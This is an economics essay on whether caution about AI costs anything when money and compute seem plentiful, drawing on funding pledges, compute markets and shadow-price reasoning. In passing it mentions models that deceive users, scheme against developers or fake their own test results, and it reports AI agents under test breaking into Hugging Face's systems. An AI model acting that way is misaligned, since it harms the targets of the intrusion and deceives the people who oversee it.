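# How much to spend on AI safety when money and computing power look plentiful

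## What plentiful resources would and would not change

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or because a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The work takes money, computing power and time. Researchers draw salaries, experiments on large models use specialised chips, and a company that tests a model for three extra months sells it three months later. Charitable funders, AI companies and governments each pay for some of this work and must decide how much to spend.

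Computing power and money now look plentiful. The leading AI companies run enormous numbers of chips, and donations may grow too. In *Manifund Essay Prize*, a call for essays from the funding platform Manifund, Austin (2026) expects a "coming torrent of funding" as people with shares in Anthropic and OpenAI sell them. Some people conclude that caution about AI now costs almost nothing, so somebody should simply pay for it.

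Caution means any step that lowers the risk from AI but requires giving something up. It includes safety research, such as studying why a model deceives its users, and testing before release. It also includes slower development and safeguards on running systems, such as a second model that checks every answer of the first and keeps chips in use all day. The conclusion that caution is free depends on the abundance assumption, that money or computing power ("compute") is so plentiful that using more of it for caution displaces nothing of value.

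### Three positions

Softer versions of the free-caution view are easier to find than the bare claim. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a set of talk notes, estimates that spending on AI is 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety, predicts "vast torrents of money" and treats the lack of systems for giving it away as the main problem. The title of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* goes further, claiming a shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of a thousand. But the argument that safety deserves a thousand times more money is about how valuable caution is, and it could be right even if every dollar had another good use. People often confuse it with the claim that caution is free, which does depend on resources being abundant.

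Some people think it matters little whether resources are plentiful, because having more of them doesn't make useless spending useful. In the forum discussion *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, one participant sees no case for spending huge sums on experiments without checking whether they could reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Another would give "very little marginal philanthropic money" to experiments that run on compute, partly because AI companies already do many of them and partly because they probably won't work. Someone replied that a project worth doing is very unlikely to stop being worth doing because it spent $10,000 on compute. That seems right, but it would be much less obvious if the project spent $10 million. The British Treasury has a similar rule for public money. Under *The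 Green Book (2026)*, an option that fails to deliver its objectives cannot be value for money, however cheap it is.

The remaining position, which economists hold almost by reflex, is that caution always displaces something. Buchanan (2008), in *Opportunity Cost*, calls a world where nobody has to give anything up a "fantasized setting without scarcity". Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes the same in a model of an AI laboratory, where each unit of compute goes to exactly one of three uses: safety research, more powerful models or paying customers.

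The free-caution view and the displacement view disagree about whether any of the resources would otherwise sit idle. The demand for proof of usefulness can be made in either case. A buyer who finds a warehouse of idle chips still has to ask whether anyone would learn anything from the proposed experiment.

### What one more unit is worth

Henderson defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its next-highest-valued alternative use. In his example, a student pays $4,000 a year in tuition, the government adds an $8,000 subsidy, and the student could have earned $20,000 in a job. The year costs $32,000, but the $20,000 in lost earnings never appears on a bill. Similarly, the accounts for safety compute include the electricity and the wear on the chips, but not the value of using those chips to serve customers.

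Marginal return is the gain from the next unit spent, as distinct from the average gain per unit so far. Suppose the first $10 million of a safety programme buys 100 points of risk reduction, on an arbitrary scale, and the next $1 million would buy 2. The programme has averaged 10 points per million, but a funder with another use worth 5 points per million should put the next million there. This is also the most obvious way that plentiful resources matter, because a funder with twice the budget works further down the list of possible grants and accepts some that it used to turn away. As the remaining grants get worse, the funder gives up less by spending on safety instead, though it still gives up something until the list runs out.

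The shadow price of a limited resource is what one more unit of it would be worth. McGraw-Hill's *An Economic Interpretation of the Dual Problem and the Simplex Method* (2021), a supplement to a textbook, works this out for a firm with three plants that makes two products:

- Plant 1 has 4 production hours a week available, Plant 2 has 12 and Plant 3 has 18.
- A batch of product A takes 1 hour in Plant 1 and 3 in Plant 3, and earns $3,000.
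- A batch of product B takes 2 hours in Plant 2 and 2 in Plant 3, and earns $5,000.

The best plan is 2 batches of A and 6 of B, for a profit of $36,000 a week. It fills Plants 2 and 3 and leaves 2 hours empty in Plant 1. An extra hour would add $1,500 to weekly profit in Plant 2 and $1,000 in Plant 3. An extra hour in Plant 1 would add nothing, because the firm already has hours there that it isn't using. Economists call such a resource a free good.

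The cost of any activity then follows by adding up:

cost = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + a₃y₃ + …

where each *a* is the amount of a resource that the activity takes and each *y* is that resource's shadow price. A batch of A costs 1 × $0 + 3 × $1,000 = $3,000. The hour in Plant 1 is free and the batch is not.

Plant 1's price of zero depends on two conditions. It applies only to the 2 empty hours, after which Plant 1 has a price like the others, and it assumes that the firm has no other use for those hours. In the lecture example of *Economical interpretation of the dual solution*, an additional hour on the busy machine brings in $8 and costs $6 to rent, for a gain of $2, while an hour on a second, partly idle machine has an opportunity cost of zero. If a neighbour offered to rent the idle machine, that opportunity cost would rise to whatever the neighbour was willing to pay. Money rarely meets the second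 condition, because a funder can keep a dollar it doesn't give away this year and earn interest on it.

### A laboratory with 100 units

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute. Its customers can use 60, capability research (the work that makes AI systems more powerful) can use 30, and safety research currently uses 5, which leaves 5 idle. The laboratory can double its safety compute without taking any from other uses, so the free-caution view is correct up to that point. Any safety compute beyond 10 units would have to come from customers or capability research.

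Now let customers be able to use 70.

| Stock | Customers can use | Capability research can use | Safety uses | Total demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 95 | 5 idle |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 105 | 5 short |
| 200 | 140 | 60 | 10 | 210 | 10 short |

With demand at 105, every unit of safety compute, including the 5 units already in use, displaces another use. If the next customer in the queue would bring in $3 of profit per unit, a unit of safety compute costs $3 on top of its running costs. A few more customers are enough to create this extra cost, even though the chips are the same.

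In the last row the laboratory has doubled its stock to 200 units, but demand has grown to 210. The shortage is the same as before in proportion and twice as large in units. The shadow price can't be inferred from the size of the stock or the amount spent on it, because it depends on what people would do with the next unit. A company that spends heavily on another hundred units usually has a use for them in mind, so there is reason to expect that the next unit would be used too.

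Gan's model has no category for idle compute. Shares for capability research, safety and customers must add up to one, and they start at 50, 5 and 45 percent. Because the model assumes that all compute is used, it cannot test whether compute is abundant, though Gan offers some support for the assumption. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In the same document, the company warns that it could end up with leased equipment poorly suited to its needs. This is the most plausible way for a laboratory that is otherwise short of compute to have some sitting idle.

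In Gan's set-up, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety provides twice as much safety compute after half a year. A laboratory can therefore expand its safety research a great deal without raising that share. Raising it from 5 to 6 percent, however, still takes a percentage point of compute from customers or capability research, just as it did when total compute was small.

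### When another input sets the limit

Safety research needs researchers as well as compute, the only input considered so far. Suppose a field has 100 safety researchers, each of whom can use 10 units of compute on worthwhile experiments. Together they can use 1,000 units. If they have 10,000, then 9,000 sit idle, and the number of researchers limits how much research gets done. The shadow price of compute has dropped to zero, as the abundance assumption requires, but a new safety project still isn't free. By the adding-up rule, a project that needs one researcher and 10 units of compute costs 10 × $0 plus the shadow price of the researcher, which is now high because each additional researcher would put 10 idle units to work.

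In a call for essays, Austin asks, "When money is plentiful, what inputs are scarce?" People are an obvious candidate. By the call's estimate, the whole field of AI safety has perhaps 1,000 full-time workers. Higher salaries can move researchers between employers within weeks, but they increase the total only as fast as new people can learn the work. Good ideas are even harder to buy, because money can fund attempts to find them but can't determine when they come. Attention is also scarce, since a grant officer whose budget doubles has no more hours to read proposals. Money can do little to save calendar time either, because a trial of a safeguard over six months of ordinary use can't be finished sooner.

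How strict is the limit? The example with 10 units per researcher assumes fixed proportions, which is the extreme case. Economists measure the general case with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which captures how readily one input can stand in for another. When σ is zero the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Below 1 they are complements, so that piling up one of them soon stops helping, and above 1 they are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. Their method was to see how compute per employee moved as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

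ln(compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, was 2.58. A 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee, which makes the two inputs easy substitutes. But researchers often need experiments close to the scale of the newest models, and those get more expensive as the models grow. A second version therefore counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and its estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two inputs are used in fixed proportions.

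Those two estimates are about as far apart as they could be, and the data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm in every year spent one third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio that comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the first estimate, but it did. Both estimates are for research on better algorithms, and safety research may differ. Safety work that can use small models will probably absorb cheap compute fairly well, and work that needs the largest models will probably hit a limit sooner.

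A serious objection to treating people as the slow input is that compute can run AI systems that do research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates compute for experiments, which could be a strong complement to researchers, from compute that runs automated researchers, which can replace them. To the extent that this works for safety research, money buys researchers as fast as it buys chips. But automated researchers would also use the 9,000 idle units. If each takes 20 units to run and another 10 for its experiments, 300 of them would use all the idle compute, and compute would have a positive shadow price again. The same progress that loosens the limit on people therefore ends the surplus that was supposed to make caution free. Some limit on people also remains, because in this model the tasks that make up research are complements and only humans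 can do some of them, though that share shrinks as the technology improves.

### Whose alternatives count

A unit of caution does not have one opportunity cost. It depends on who is paying and what else that payer could have done.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* discusses a paper that values a statistical life at $10 million, the amount per death avoided that governments use when they judge safety measures. On that basis, the paper justifies spending $100,000 per person to remove a 1 percent risk of death. A commenter replies that the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less. This is a valid objection for philanthropic funders who care about lives wherever they are, because they can send money almost anywhere. It shows that $10 million is the wrong benchmark for them, but safety grants could still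 be a good use of their money, since a grant might also avert a death for far less than $10 million.

A laboratory could spend its safety money on improving performance instead. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models developers who split their spending between the two, and calls the performance lost to safety a safety tax. Some safety work offsets part of this tax. In an exchange begun by ceselder in *ceselder's shortform*, one side points out that no company wants a product that leaks personal data or fakes the results of its own software tests, so work on those faults also helps sales. The other side accepts this for some work but doubts it for research into how models function internally or into models that scheme against their developers. Money for that research could have gone into a more profitable product. The cost of safety work to a laboratory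 therefore varies a good deal from one project to the next, even when every project uses the same chips.

The UK government's *Green Book* defines value for money as the best use of a constrained budget for UK residents. The option of saving a life abroad for $5,000, which complicates the philanthropist's decision, therefore mostly drops out of the government's. But officials must also count costs to businesses and households, and the guidance covers regulations as well as spending. A rule that made laboratories delay their models by six months might cost the Treasury almost nothing, but officials would still have to count any benefits people lost by waiting longer for the models.

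The UK government guidance also calls for officials to calculate "switching values", meaning how far a key assumption would have to move before an option stopped being value for money. These are useful to anyone unsure whether chips or dollars are abundant. If a safety programme would still be worth buying at a price of $3 per unit of displaced compute, the case for it does not rely on abundance, whereas the case for a programme that is no longer worth buying at ten cents relies on it entirely.

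## Testing whether money is plentiful

A pledge to give away shares in an AI company is several steps away from a salary for a safety researcher. The donor has to keep the promise, somebody has to sell the shares and pay out the money, and part of it has to go to AI safety instead of malaria nets or a food bank. The steps multiply:

safety money per year = value of assets pledged × share of pledges kept × share paid out each year × share of payments that goes to safety

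Headlines usually give only the amount pledged. Suppose donors pledge $370 billion, keep every promise, pay out 10 percent a year and send 5 percent of that to safety. Safety work then gets $1.85 billion a year. If donors keep only half of their promises and pay out 2 percent a year, with the same share going to safety, the same $370 billion pledge provides $185 million a year.

### What donors have promised

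The $370 billion figure is an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she added up the charitable wealth of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, drew on her model in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He put the new giving at around $40 billion a year, which is four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

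Berger's figure depends on Anthropic and OpenAI both listing on the stock market and on donors paying out 10 percent of their assets every year. Ten percent of $370 billion is $37 billion, which he rounded up. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Ransohoff thought the sum could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and payout rates rose. Doubling the valuations at a 10 percent payout gives $74 billion, so to reach $100 billion donors would also have to pay out 13 or 14 percent a year.

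Four promises make up most of the money:

- OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", its name for technical work that makes AI less risky. The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).
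- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, values this at $112 billion at the price of the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.
- Anthropic itself has committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, as it announced in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). They were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price.
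- Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company's matching scheme would add about $53 billion. These are estimates by the news site TechCrunch, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports.

Published totals vary with what they include. TechCrunch's $156 billion covers the Public Benefit Fund, the employees and the match, but not the founders. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) counts almost $300 billion, including Elon Musk's plan to give a SpaceX share to every child in America. These totals can't meaningfully be added together, and none of them is an estimate of money for AI safety.

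In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment because Anthropic has already transferred the shares. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving the money away.

### What they have paid

Only one of the two listings in Berger's projection has happened. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, after selling 980 million shares at $83 each the day before. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO on record. OpenAI has not listed. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the IPO had slipped to 2027. By 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it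 in the first half of that year.

The Anthropic listing has released very little money so far, because most holders have signed lock-up agreements that bar them from selling. According to Canelakes, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, and many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Founders are locked up for up to 365 days, though some of their shares may be released around day 180. An earlier release on 15 December covers up to 303 million shares, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). Once their shares are released, some donors will put them into donor-advised funds, which give the tax deduction immediately but set no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

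A few gifts have gone out anyway. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar groups. That money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. The US Treasury Secretary says at least one founder also plans to donate to a savings scheme for American children.

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, and it plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. 理财随手记 (2026), an account on the Chinese site Sina Finance, reports that the Foundation approved the full $1 billion within about eight months and had paid out several hundred million. The article is labeled as AI-generated, so the payment figure needs confirmation.

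An increase in the Foundation's grants from $41 million to $1 billion in a year would be remarkable, but still far less than the projection assumes. Its grants in 2025 came to about 0.025 percent of its assets, and $1 billion would be 0.6 percent. At the 10 percent in Ransohoff's model, the Foundation alone would pay out almost $17 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to fulfil.

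### What reaches AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation's website lists AI resilience as one of three initial programmes, so not all of its $1 billion for 2026 is for safety. In May it put $250 million towards studying AI's effects on jobs and the economy. In October it announced another $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). If both sums count towards the $1 billion, 30% of it went to other purposes, even before counting disease research.

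Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may contribute even less to AI safety. The company says it keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value, and its example of what the Fund might do is helping workers who lose out to AI. Its other recent commitments include $200 million for labour market research and $150 million for fellowships at nonprofits. The commitment closest to safety funding is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes classes that money as policy spending, not charity.

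Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. It is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of that is a single $1 billion allocation to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, and Coefficient calls the increase a one-off. The rest has to cover AI, farm animal welfare, scientific research and everything else it funds.

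The grantmaker Julian Hazell has given Coefficient's totals for technical AI safety as $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. Berger put all of Coefficient's 2025 giving at about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's, which implies $800 million to $1 billion, so technical safety got roughly 14 to 18 percent. The technical safety figure excludes grants for AI policy, and it would probably have been higher if Coefficient had had more staff to assess proposals. A single award of $36.6 million to the research group Redwood Research in November 2025 equals about a quarter of that year's figure.

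Government funding is smaller still. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has £27 million in total, not per year, and about £5.6 million of that comes from OpenAI.

The companies' own investment is much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). That is almost $19 billion a year, about 130 times Coefficient's technical safety grants in 2025. The ratio falls within Manifund's range of 100 to 1,000 for the whole field, but the two amounts measure different things. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers and part of its spending on safety research, while Coefficient's figure includes none of Anthropic's safety spending. Adding the other laboratories' computing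 bills would raise the ratio, and counting all in-house safety work would lower it.

None of these corrections is large enough to close the gap. But the gap doesn't make money for safety any easier to get, because a charity that wants to hire two researchers can't use Anthropic's computing budget.

### Money that moves with share prices

Redwood is one example of why the source of the money matters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside analysts, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Berger says this kind of safety organisation would not exist without philanthropy.

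Most of Coefficient's money has so far come from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The next large sums would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that groups like Redwood investigate. TNW concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", which means that if the shares fall, the budget for that scrutiny falls too.

Anthropic's first two weeks of trading indicate roughly how large the effect is. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, and their pledge covers about 1.35 billion of them. The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares.

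| Anthropic share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| About $59 (last private funding round) | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| $83 (IPO, 18 November) | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| $73.85 (low, 25 November) | $100 billion | $63 billion |
| $122.18 (record, 3 December) | $165 billion | $103 billion |

*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gives the private-round values, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low and the record. In the eight days between the low and the record, the founders' pledge gained about $65 billion on paper, more than a year and a half of the giving Berger projects. No charity could sensibly have changed its hiring plans in response.

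The Public Benefit Fund strengthens the link because a rise in Anthropic's value can increase the number of shares the Fund holds as well as their price. For each 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, its board may add another 2 percent of the company. If the baseline is the IPO price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50 a share and would be worth roughly $42 billion.

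Share prices often fall sharply after large IPOs. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the bank Truist of 32 of the biggest IPOs, in which more than half of the stocks lost at least 50 percent at some point in their first year. The founders' lock-up covers roughly the same period. If Anthropic's shares halved from the IPO price and stayed there, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion by the time they could sell freely.

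OpenAI's shares can lose value even though they aren't traded on a stock market. In September the company sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it cut the target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI, so its share of the $150 billion difference is over $37 billion, or about a year of projected AI giving.

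TNW adds that the case for scrutiny grows stronger just when share prices fall, but that depends on why they fall. If investors sell because AI has turned out weaker than they expected, the danger has probably shrunk along with the budget. Rising prices may mean that the technology is advancing quickly, so the money arrives when safety work needs it most. Some philanthropists deliberately choose investments that follow this pattern, a strategy called mission hedging. The strategy fails when prices fall but the systems remain as capable as before, for example after a serious accident or when companies cannot repay their debts. It also does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when an investigator's future income depends on the company under investigation.

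### Would diversified endowments help?

Donors could sell their AI shares and diversify, as universities do with their endowments. A foundation that holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares and pays out 10 percent a year has a yearly budget of $1 billion. If the shares lose half their value, the budget falls to $500 million. If the foundation had first moved half of the money into assets that held their value, the budget would fall to $750 million.

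This would help a good deal, but less than calculated, because AI companies now make up much of the stock market. If the other half of the portfolio is an ordinary share index that drops 20 percent in the same slump, the budget is $650 million. Anthropic's shares don't closely track the market from day to day. On 23 November the Nasdaq index rose about 6 percent after Jensen Huang returned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4 percent. But a single day is little evidence of what would happen in a general loss of faith in AI, which would be a much harder test.

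The bigger problem is that a donor has to sell before diversifying, and the lock-ups prevent most Anthropic holders from selling now. Once the lock-ups end, the founders at least won't need to hold their shares to keep control, because a founder who keeps only 2 percent of their original stake can still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. The OpenAI Foundation is less free to sell because its shares have no public market.

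Coefficient is the most diversified example available, in that its money comes mainly from an older fortune, made from Facebook. But its founders also invested early in Anthropic, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, is a large AI developer. Meta's shares lost about 64 percent of their value in 2022, the same year the other big funder of AI safety disappeared.

### When the money vanished

In 2021 many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, believed the movement had more money than good uses for it. Benjamin Todd, then head of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to its causes and that this sum had grown 37 percent a year since 2015. Grants came to about $420 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of the committed money. People called the difference a "funding overhang". Most of the money belonged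 to Moskovitz and Tuna, and to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. It also gave outside individuals budgets to make their own grants. People relied on this money when they left jobs and started organisations, which looked reasonable for most of 2022.

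FTX collapsed in about ten days. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been using the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the Fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

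Most grantees who were waiting for a payment had to find the money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for replacement funding, but it also paused most new commitments in its long-term programmes while it decided how far to raise its funding bar, the minimum good per dollar it would accept.

Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it. American bankruptcy law lets an insolvent company's administrators try to recover certain payments from the previous two years, and the Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, decided to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million. Believing in the overhang left these groups worse off than if they had never received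 the grants, since some had already spent money on staff and projects.

Anthropic is a very different company from FTX. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud, while Anthropic reported $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Once a charity has sold donated Anthropic shares, a later fall in the share price doesn't reduce the cash it received. But plans that depend on money still to come are at risk, as they were with FTX. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That is harder than it looks with Anthropic, because a charity could win support from a founder, a dozen employees and the Public Benefit Fund and still depend on a single company's share price.

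## Testing whether computing power is plentiful

Anthropic has more money than it can quickly turn into chips. At the end of June 2026 it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That was more than 14 times what it had spent on compute in the previous six months. But Anthropic wrote in its IPO registration statement that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its cash this year will mostly pay for chips it can use next year.

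A company about to sell shares has a reason to tell investors that customers want more than it can supply, so the claim needs support from evidence that Anthropic doesn't control.

### Fast growth and faster demand

Compute can grow very quickly and still be scarce if demand grows at least as fast. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, estimates that this was equivalent to about 100,000, then 400,000, then 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI's compute therefore grew roughly fourfold each year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Gan calculates from the registration statement that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute also quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion.

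Anthropic's revenue grew far more over the same twelve months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives an increase of 1,368 percent, to almost 15 times the earlier level. The company earned $0.40 for each dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If chips had been arriving faster than customers, that ratio would probably have fallen. Revenue is an imperfect measure of demand, since it also depends on prices and on how many customers each chip can serve, but these would have to account for much of the growth to reverse the conclusion that demand grew faster than supply.

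More efficient models might seem to offer a way out. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. But cheaper models also attract more use, and the effect on total compute depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose a laboratory halves the compute needed per token (the small unit of text that a model reads or writes) and halves its price too. If ε stays the same at every price, use goes up by a factor of 2^ε, so:

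new compute ÷ old compute = ½ × 2^ε = 2^(ε − 1)

The laboratory needs 13 percent less compute than before if ε is 0.8, and 7 percent more if ε is 1.1. Gan cites short-run estimates by Demirer and colleagues that put ε just above 1. At that value, efficiency gains would slightly increase the demand for chips if laboratories passed their savings on in lower prices. The response could be larger over longer periods, when customers have time to build new products around cheaper models.

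The laboratories also use their own models. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Even if outside demand leveled off, agents like these would still have uses for more chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid other users of compute for a while, but not for very long. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ranks posts on social media, runs other companies' models and serves ordinary cloud customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world total and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry, they reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. After that, their compute can grow only about as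 fast as the world makes chips.

### Signs of rationing

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that by spring 2026 Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. The Information found that Claude had become less reliable as server capacity fell behind demand. The rental price of AI chips is better evidence because many buyers and sellers set it. Epoch AI found that the hourly price had risen about 30 percent by May 2026, and it considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a separate estimate by Emberson and Sevilla that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

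Because of these limits, a chip is worth more to Anthropic than the price it pays. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or $6.84 of revenue per dollar of serving cost. About $5.50 of that remained after partner fees and marketing. If the next customer were as profitable as the average one, moving a dollar of compute from customers to safety would cost Anthropic about $5.50.

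The next customer is probably worth less. When a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee hits a usage limit, raising the limit brings Anthropic no extra revenue, at least immediately. So the shadow price of compute could be well below $5.50. But when demand exceeds its own capacity, Anthropic also buys short-term capacity at a higher cost per unit than its long contracts, which it would not do if its chips were idle.

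Anthropic creates this shortage itself, in that it could end the usage limits by moving chips from research to customers. Gan takes this as a sign that Anthropic values research compute above the revenue those chips would earn. The choice shows that its research compute is also highly valuable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has compute to spare.

Further up the supply chain, memory and electricity limit how fast anyone can add capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, made up 63 percent of chip component costs, up from 52 percent in early 2024. A memory shortage could explain the rise, but designers could also be putting more memory on each chip. Large data centres may also need new grid connections and power plants. In June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify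 or reform their rules for connecting such large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

Buyers have responded by reserving capacity years ahead. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, and it has signed about $245 billion more since then. It also rents data centres built by a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. In May SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for them (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October the agreed payment had grown to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered.

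### How laboratories divide their compute

A laboratory that is short of chips still decides who gets them. The available figures show fairly well how computing power is split between research and development and customers, but they give much less information about safety.

| Laboratory and period | Research and development | Paying customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Press reports of investor documents |
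| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Not given | Epoch AI estimate, cited by Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62%, with free users and internal use | At most 38% | Registration statement |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion (66%), with internal use | At most $2.38 billion (27%) | Registration statement |

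The OpenAI figure for 2024 leaves out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so the true customer share was higher. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading its research costs over several years. Epoch AI guessed this meant two years and doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, the share for research and development falls from 74 to 69 percent. The documents dated from September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last quarter.

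Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs of the models it released. A laboratory can't easily take chips out of a training run halfway through, but it can replace one experiment with another. A safety experiment is therefore most likely to displace a capability experiment of about the same size.

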